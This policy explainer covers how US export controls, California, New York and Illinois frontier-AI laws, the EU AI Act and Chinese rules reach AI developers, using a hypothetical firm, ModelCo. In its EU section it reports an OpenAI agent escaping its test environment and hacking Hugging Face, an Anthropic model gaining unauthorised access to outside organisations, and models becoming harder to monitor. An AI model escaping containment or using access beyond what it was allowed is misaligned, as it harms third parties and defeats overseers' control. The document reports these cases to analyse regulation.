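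Using export controls may weaken them in the longer term. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. Buyers may accept a somewhat worse product if nobody can cut off their access to it.

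### The power over models since June

The Commerce Department has kept this power but has not written rules for it. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. A developer that declines to take part therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received, so the scheme is less voluntary than the executive order suggests.

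In November 2026 the Commerce Department removed model weights from the control list, along with most of the January 2025 rule that had put them there. That rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so developers could tell whether it applied to them. Commerce can still impose a licence requirement on a developer by letter, but developers no longer have a published threshold to check.

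### The chip rules at the end of 2026

The controls on chips are much more detailed. They depend on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, where the buyer has its headquarters and, since November, who will use it remotely.

BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Since January 2026, BIS has decided case by case whether to approve applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. It presumes that it will refuse applications for anything more powerful.

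To export chips such as the H200 to China, the seller must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for theirs. It can ship no more than half as many to China as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

A Chinese company may have a better chance of getting an H200 chip delivered to Beijing than to its own subsidiary in Malaysia. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences. BIS presumes that it will refuse these, even for an H200.

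The same company could usually rent the chip in Malaysia instead until 19 November, when a rule meant to close this gap took effect. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, compared with about 300,000 in Colossus 1. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

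Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS is controlling remote access through the supply of chips, so it does not have to prove that each Chinese login is an export. This makes the rule easier to defend legally than the Anthropic order, although Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

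The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

Enforcing the rules may be harder than writing them. As of July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

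## How far California, New York and Illinois can reach

A US state can pass its own laws, sue in its own courts and question people on its territory, but it has no power over exports or foreign policy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state can reach their executives, offices and bank accounts much as a home country can, whereas Norway can reach only ModelCo's rented servers.

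California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about catastrophic risks from frontier models. About 72 million people live in the three states, a fifth of the US population. Developers rarely make a separate model for one state, and anyone in the world can read the safety documents California requires companies to post on their websites.

### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It counts as "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

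Many clauses in the state statutes are identical, which supports the finding in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they share a common template. New York originally used the cost of computing to decide which companies to cover. According to the National Law Review, Governor Hochul negotiated the switch to California's revenue threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes an emerging "patchwork" of state rules.

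Because the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold measures computing power rather than ability, a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could build a leading model that none of the three laws covers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

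The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and any outside testing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

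| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
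| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Developers have to report only some safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or what the laws define as a catastrophe. Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led to a worldwide shutdown under federal export law, would probably not have been reportable in any of the three states. Developers do have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

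Of the three states, only Illinois makes developers pay for an independent audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on site. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's lease of the Colossus data centres can cost $1 million every 35 minutes. Only large developers face these penalties, so a start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must publish a report about the model but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't. None of the three laws lets the state block a model's release because the model is dangerous. But a company that breaks its own published framework would have to defend itself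 in public, and perhaps to investors, so the laws may have more influence than the fines alone would.

### Would moving to Texas help?

Suppose ModelCo moves its head office from San Francisco to Austin, as some companies (reportedly including OpenAI) have considered doing, but keeps offering its model nationwide.

New York's law would still apply to ModelCo because it has customers in Manhattan, even if it had no office there. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" within the state, and to "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else for use, copying or modification. Davis Wright Tremaine also reads the law as covering developers that make their models available in New York, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*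 (2026).

Illinois uses similar wording. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and contacts. New York has the same requirement, and both states can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. The Illinois clauses on frameworks, audits and incidents have no geographical limit of their own.

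*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". No clause requires the developer to have its headquarters in California or to train its models there. California courts normally presume that the legislature did not intend to regulate conduct that happens entirely elsewhere, so they would probably look for some connection to the state, most obviously that the developer offers its model to Californians.

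ModelCo would therefore still be subject to all three laws if it moved to Texas but kept serving customers in those states. To escape the laws, it would have to withdraw the model from all three markets and stop developing and running it there. The same reasoning applies to foreign developers. If Alibaba trained a model above the threshold and offered it in New York, the RAISE Act would apply, though the state might have as much trouble collecting a penalty as the Greek regulator had with Clearview.

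Moving could make a difference for models that a company never releases. If ModelCo built a model entirely in Texas and used it only there, the RAISE Act would not cover it. Illinois could not demand a disclosure statement for it, and California would have a much weaker claim to regulate it than to regulate a product sold in Los Angeles. Moving only the head office would not be enough, because a model that researchers in New York helped to build has been developed there "in part". ModelCo would have to move its researchers too, and many might refuse.

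SB 53 also protects staff who work on safety and report serious dangers or violations. Employees who face retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees. Courts could apply these protections most easily to people who work in California, so moving the safety team out of the state might weaken the protections even if the company's other duties stayed the same.

Collecting a penalty would also become a little harder. American states must generally honour each other's civil judgments, but an old exception covers penalties owed to another state. In 2011 Nevada's highest court relied on that exception to refuse to enforce fines that Oakland had won against a billboard company in a California court. Texas judges might likewise refuse to enforce a California penalty against ModelCo. California could still try to collect from ModelCo's property in the state and from money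 that Californian customers owed it.

### The limits on regulating other states' companies

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or pass laws that burden interstate trade far more than their local benefits justify. A developer could argue that California is in effect setting rules for a laboratory in Texas.

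The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling meat from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in those states had to change their barns or lose the Californian market. The Court refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it has large effects elsewhere.

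This decision makes the frontier AI laws difficult to challenge. They treat developers from California and Texas alike, and publishing a safety framework costs much less than rebuilding barns. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The argument about burdens on trade would be stronger if states made conflicting demands, such as one requiring a test that another prohibited. For now, the three laws are similar enough that one set of documents can satisfy most of their requirements.

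A company's head office may give a state a weaker claim to regulate it than its customers do. California once required residents who resold works of art to pay the artist a royalty, even if the sale took place in another state. A federal appeals court struck down that part of the law in 2015 because it regulated sales outside California. The pork decision may have made such challenges harder to win, but California would still have a stronger legal case for regulating a Texan company's sales in Los Angeles than a Californian company's sales in Houston.

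### The executive order against state AI laws

Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both pre-emption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* shows that Congress was still divided that month over whether to pre-empt state laws, including in bills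 to protect children online.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Illinois followed in July with a stricter law. By November New York had opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The order may have discouraged other states from passing similar laws, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

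### xAI's suit over training data

xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013. It requires developers to publish information about the data they used to train their systems. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes it as applying to generative AI systems "made publicly available to Californians", which again makes the company's location irrelevant.

xAI sued in federal court at the end of December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of training data was a trade secret, so forcing it to publish the details would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech by compelling it to make statements, and that the requirements were too vague. The judge refused to pause the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. This was a preliminary ruling,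 so xAI could still win the case.

xAI's main arguments concern what a government may force a company to publish, and they would apply even if xAI did all its business in California. A win for xAI could therefore threaten other disclosure laws, including federal ones. SB 53 is less exposed to the trade secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York and Illinois allow the same.

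### State law in the federal proposals

Congress poses a greater threat to the state laws than the courts do, though its members have become less eager to override them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

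States would have kept their power over how people use AI and how companies deploy it, according to Your AI Reference (2026), but California would have lost AB 2013. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal audits. It would have been hard to decide whether SB 53 regulates development or deployment, because a company has to publish a report when it deploys a model, but much of the report covers how it assessed the model beforehand.

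Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum standards into a "federal ceiling", ArcaMax reported. States would have been unable to respond to new dangers for three years, even if Congress did nothing about them. The argument for pre-emption, that a single national rule spares developers from following fifty different ones, is weaker while only three states have frontier laws and those laws are so similar.

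Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Republican Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its aim as setting uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

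However, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI proposals as of early December would override stronger state laws. The three are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, a power the three state laws do not provide. If any of them passed, ModelCo would have federal duties in Texas and would keep its state duties wherever it offered the model.

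The state laws already allow federal rules to substitute for some or all of their requirements. California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. New York can do the same, but the developer must also send the state copies of its federal reports. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits at least as demanding as the act's.

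## How the EU reaches foreign developers through its market

The European Union has little AI compute and only one well-known developer of large models, Mistral. But about 450 million people live there, and a developer that wants to sell to them has to follow the EU's AI Act, even if all its chips and engineers are in America.

### Who has to follow the AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, so the term includes every frontier model. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether or not it charges for it. ModelCo comes under the Act once French customers can use its model, even if the model runs only in Tennessee. A Chinese developer that offers Europeans a free download also comes under the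 Act.

All these companies, which the Act calls providers, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian, New York and Illinois laws.

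A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases a model there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. This gives officials someone in Europe to write to. The Greek regulator had no such contact for Clearview and tried to deliver the company's penalty notice through a consulate. However, a representative need not hold any of the provider's money, and a company that ignores the rest of the Act might not appoint one.

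Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. ModelCo would therefore deal with the same officials whether it put its European office in Dublin or Munich. National regulators enforce privacy law, however, so companies may benefit from having their European base in a country with a slow regulator.

### The powers since 2 August 2026

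Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR notes that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, and that the EU's recent decision to postpone other parts of the Act did not change these dates.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access that may include the model weights. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one of these requests.

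The Commission can also act before it opens a formal case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. The regulation sets procedural rules based on the Act's provisions on evaluations and fines, so a developer might challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Commission can't use the regulation to give itself a new power to ban models.

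Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years.

### How large a fine could be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. A smaller company could still be fined up to €15 million, which is half the annual turnover of a developer that takes in €30 million.

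Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. In 2026, the Commission could fine it at most 3% of that, or about $12.1 billion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a similar estimate of more than €9 billion.

In competition cases, the preceding year is the one before the Commission's decision, and the same will presumably be true here. This makes a big difference for a fast-growing company. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, much more than it earned in all of 2025. A fine in 2027 would be based on revenue from the whole of 2026, so the maximum would be at least $489 million. If Anthropic keeps growing, a slower investigation would raise the maximum further.

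A developer could lose more from having to withdraw its model than from a fine. Suppose ModelCo earns 15% of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine would equal about ten weeks of its EU revenue. If it had to withdraw its only model, it would lose all its EU revenue for as long as the model stayed off the market.

The Commission could probably collect a fine from a large American developer. EU countries must enforce its fines through their own courts, and Anthropic, for example, has several offices and many customers in the EU. A Chinese developer that offers free downloads and has no European office could be as hard to collect from as Clearview.

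### The first requests for information

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. On 26 August, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

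The Commission sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

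The AI Office was also looking into two incidents that happened during testing in the summer. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that can take actions on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

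Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

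A fine could take years. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in a similar way. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028.

### Does the Act cover a model that nobody in Europe can use?

The escaped models were still being tested, so the companies may argue that the Act did not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

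The Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that these definitions reinforce each other. The main duties apply to providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so it may have no duties for a model it never releases.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a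 laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

This comparison explains why the EU would want to regulate such a model, but the Act makes no exception for escapes. The closest it comes is a sentence that keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI did not intend its agent to attack Hugging Face.

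People familiar with the investigation gave Bloomberg another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has more support in the text, because some duties begin before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

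OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in the EU, so the Commission could argue that they must keep their test environments secure as part of managing the risks of those products. The companies could reply that each duty concerns a particular model, and that the models they were testing were not yet on the market. OpenAI might also argue that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, when the Commission could not impose fines until August. The Commission could answer that the duties had already applied for a year and that any failures continued after it gained the power to fine.

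The table shows how the Act would probably apply to ModelCo.

| What ModelCo does | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to French customers from servers in Tennessee | Yes |
| Lets Europeans download the weights for free | Yes |
| Tests an advanced model in San Francisco before selling it in Europe | Mostly not until release, but ModelCo must notify the Commission |
| Uses a model only for its own research | Probably not |
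| Loses control of a test model, which then attacks a company in Paris | Disputed |

A model that ModelCo uses only internally could still come under the Act if ModelCo's products depend on it. The Act's preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that this exemption did not apply if the model checked every answer that ModelCo's French customers received. That argument would be much weaker if the model only helped researchers design the next one.

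California has a clearer claim than the EU to regulate developers' internal use of their models, because SB 53 expressly covers the risks from it. The effects principle in international law would probably let the EU pass a similar rule for models that cause substantial harm in Europe, but the EU would have to amend the AI Act.

The dispute matters less for information requests. Even if the Act did not cover the escaped models, the Commission could ask whether the same weaknesses affect models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe.

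### When companies follow EU rules everywhere

EU rules sometimes change what companies do in other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that must meet a strict EU standard may follow it everywhere, even where no government requires it, because making one version of a product can be cheaper than making two.

Bradford lists five conditions for this. The EU must have a large market, the ability to enforce its rules, and stricter standards than other places. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be impractical or too expensive for a company to treat the EU separately, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

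For example, Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU law requiring that charging port on phones sold from the end of 2024. Making iPhones with different ports for different markets would have complicated production for little benefit. Software is often easier to vary by region. When another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU.

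AI models have some features of both. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will rarely do it twice for one market. If EU rules make ModelCo remove some data before training, or improve the security of its weights, customers in Texas will get a model trained and secured the same way. But ModelCo can easily change what the model does for each customer. It could label AI-generated pictures in France but not in Texas.

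The AI Act's duties on security and risk assessment seem likely to affect models worldwide. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties. They test the same models for safety that they sell outside the EU.

It is hard to tell how much the EU has changed foreign developers' behaviour. Major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, and both the EU and California now require them. A company that follows the similar rules in both places may be responding to either government, or mainly to its own worries about safety.

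Training data may be a better test of the Brussels effect, because developers have strong reasons to keep it secret. Euractiv reports that many developers had given the EU only brief summaries of their training data, or none at all. The effect therefore looks weak here so far, since a rule that companies are not following in Europe is unlikely to change what they do elsewhere.

### When companies keep a product out of Europe

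Some companies have responded to EU rules by withholding products from the EU. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release an upcoming Llama model that could handle both images and text there, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. Meta still released text-only versions in the EU, but its licence for the versions that handle images excluded people and companies based there.

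Meta let people download Llama for free, so it lost little money by excluding Europeans. A developer that sells subscriptions would lose much more. Developers may also be less willing to leave a market once they have customers there. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in 2023 that the company might leave Europe, but it stayed.

Delays are probably more common than permanent withdrawal. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. A delay costs a company only part of its European sales and gives it time to see how officials interpret a new rule.

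ModelCo's choice would depend on the rule. It would probably meet a security standard everywhere, because the same weights serve all its customers. If the EU required a warning on every answer, ModelCo might show the warning only to users in the EU. It would be most likely to keep a new product out of the EU if the rule were unclear, the possible fine were large and the product would earn little there.

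### European customers and American supply

Europe's shortage of compute makes it harder to replace a model that the Commission removes, though it does not weaken the Act's legal claim, which depends on where a company offers its model. All of Europe has less compute than OpenAI alone uses. If the Commission banned every leading American model, it would hurt the people it meant to protect, because European companies would have to rely on weaker models from Mistral or on Chinese ones.

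Banning one company's model would harm Europe much less. If the Commission made Anthropic withdraw a model, its customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, and Anthropic would risk losing them permanently. This makes the threat of a ban more credible, though it would be less credible if one developer's models were much better than the rest, or if all the developers broke the same rule.

Some developers also earn less in the EU than its population would lead one to expect. Anthropic, for example, earned most of its 2025 revenue in the United States and only part of the rest in the EU. It could leave the EU market if complying with a rule would cost more than its business there is worth, but the Act's current duties appear to cost far less.

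The US government has more power over supply than the Commission does. The Commission can stop ModelCo from selling to Europeans, but it can't make ModelCo keep selling to them. The US government can cut off Europeans even if ModelCo wants to serve them, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Either can therefore block an American developer's model in the EU.

The two governments could also give a developer conflicting orders. If the Commission asked for a copy of ModelCo's weights, sending them to Brussels would be an export, and the Commerce Department could require a licence by letter. ModelCo would then risk a European fine if it withheld the weights and American penalties if it sent them without a licence. It would probably obey the American government, which could do it far more harm. Letting European officials test the model on ModelCo's own servers might avoid the problem,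 although the June order also required a licence for remote access.

The United States can also retaliate through trade. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business despite earlier American warnings, and President Trump threatened tariffs in response. Such threats don't always stop the Commission, but tariffs would fall on European exporters such as carmakers, whose governments may then press it to settle with a developer. The Act lets the Commission settle by making a company's promises legally binding and closing the case.

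The Commission therefore has most influence when the changes it wants would cost a developer less than losing its European customers, and when Washington does not strongly object. It is trying to win more support in Washington. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss an agreement with Congress, but expected this to take time.

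## How China governs its developers and what outsiders can do

Chinese frontier developers have most of their founders, engineers, offices and bank accounts in China, so the Chinese government has the same kind of power over them that the US government has over Anthropic. It also decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use.

### Registration and testing

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim rules. They must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes ordinary chatbots, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

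A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including inciting people to overthrow the state and leaking trade secrets. The company collects at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions.

Registration lets officials block a model before it reaches the market, which none of the three American state laws allows. But the interim rules do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. The EU's AI Act also leaves a gap for internal models.

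Chinese courts can also hold a developer responsible for harm. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to AI software, so a victim has to show both that the model caused harm and that the provider was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is stricter for robots.

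On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The legislation would also cover data, computing power and important uses of AI, and officials plan to monitor AI's effects on jobs. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports of the announcement. If the standards apply from the start of development, they could close the gap for internal models.

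### Control over technology, investment and people

China has its own export controls. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not send abroad without a licence, and in 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to individual users. At the time, the US government was trying to make ByteDance, a Beijing company, sell TikTok's American business. The change meant ByteDance would need the Chinese government's permission to hand over the algorithm that made the app valuable.

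The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly review foreign investments that may affect national security. Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a foreign buyer must notify them before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as "key technologies". A buyer with less than half the shares may still have control if it can materially influence the company's staff, finances or technology. The review can take 105 working days, or longer in special cases, and officials can order the parties to undo a deal.

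The Communist Party also has a presence inside many companies. Its rules call for a party branch wherever there are at least three members, and company law requires firms to accommodate one. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work. These laws and shareholdings are public, but there is much less evidence of how often officials use them to tell AI developers what to do.

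Chinese law lets officials cite national security to stop a citizen from leaving the country. Most accounts of restrictions on AI researchers come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

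### Manus leaves for Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, a few months after launching Manus, the company recast itself as Singaporean and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Butterfly Effect was not a frontier developer, since it built Manus on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

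Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 the NDRC summoned two Manus founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. The founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the purchase had complied with the law.

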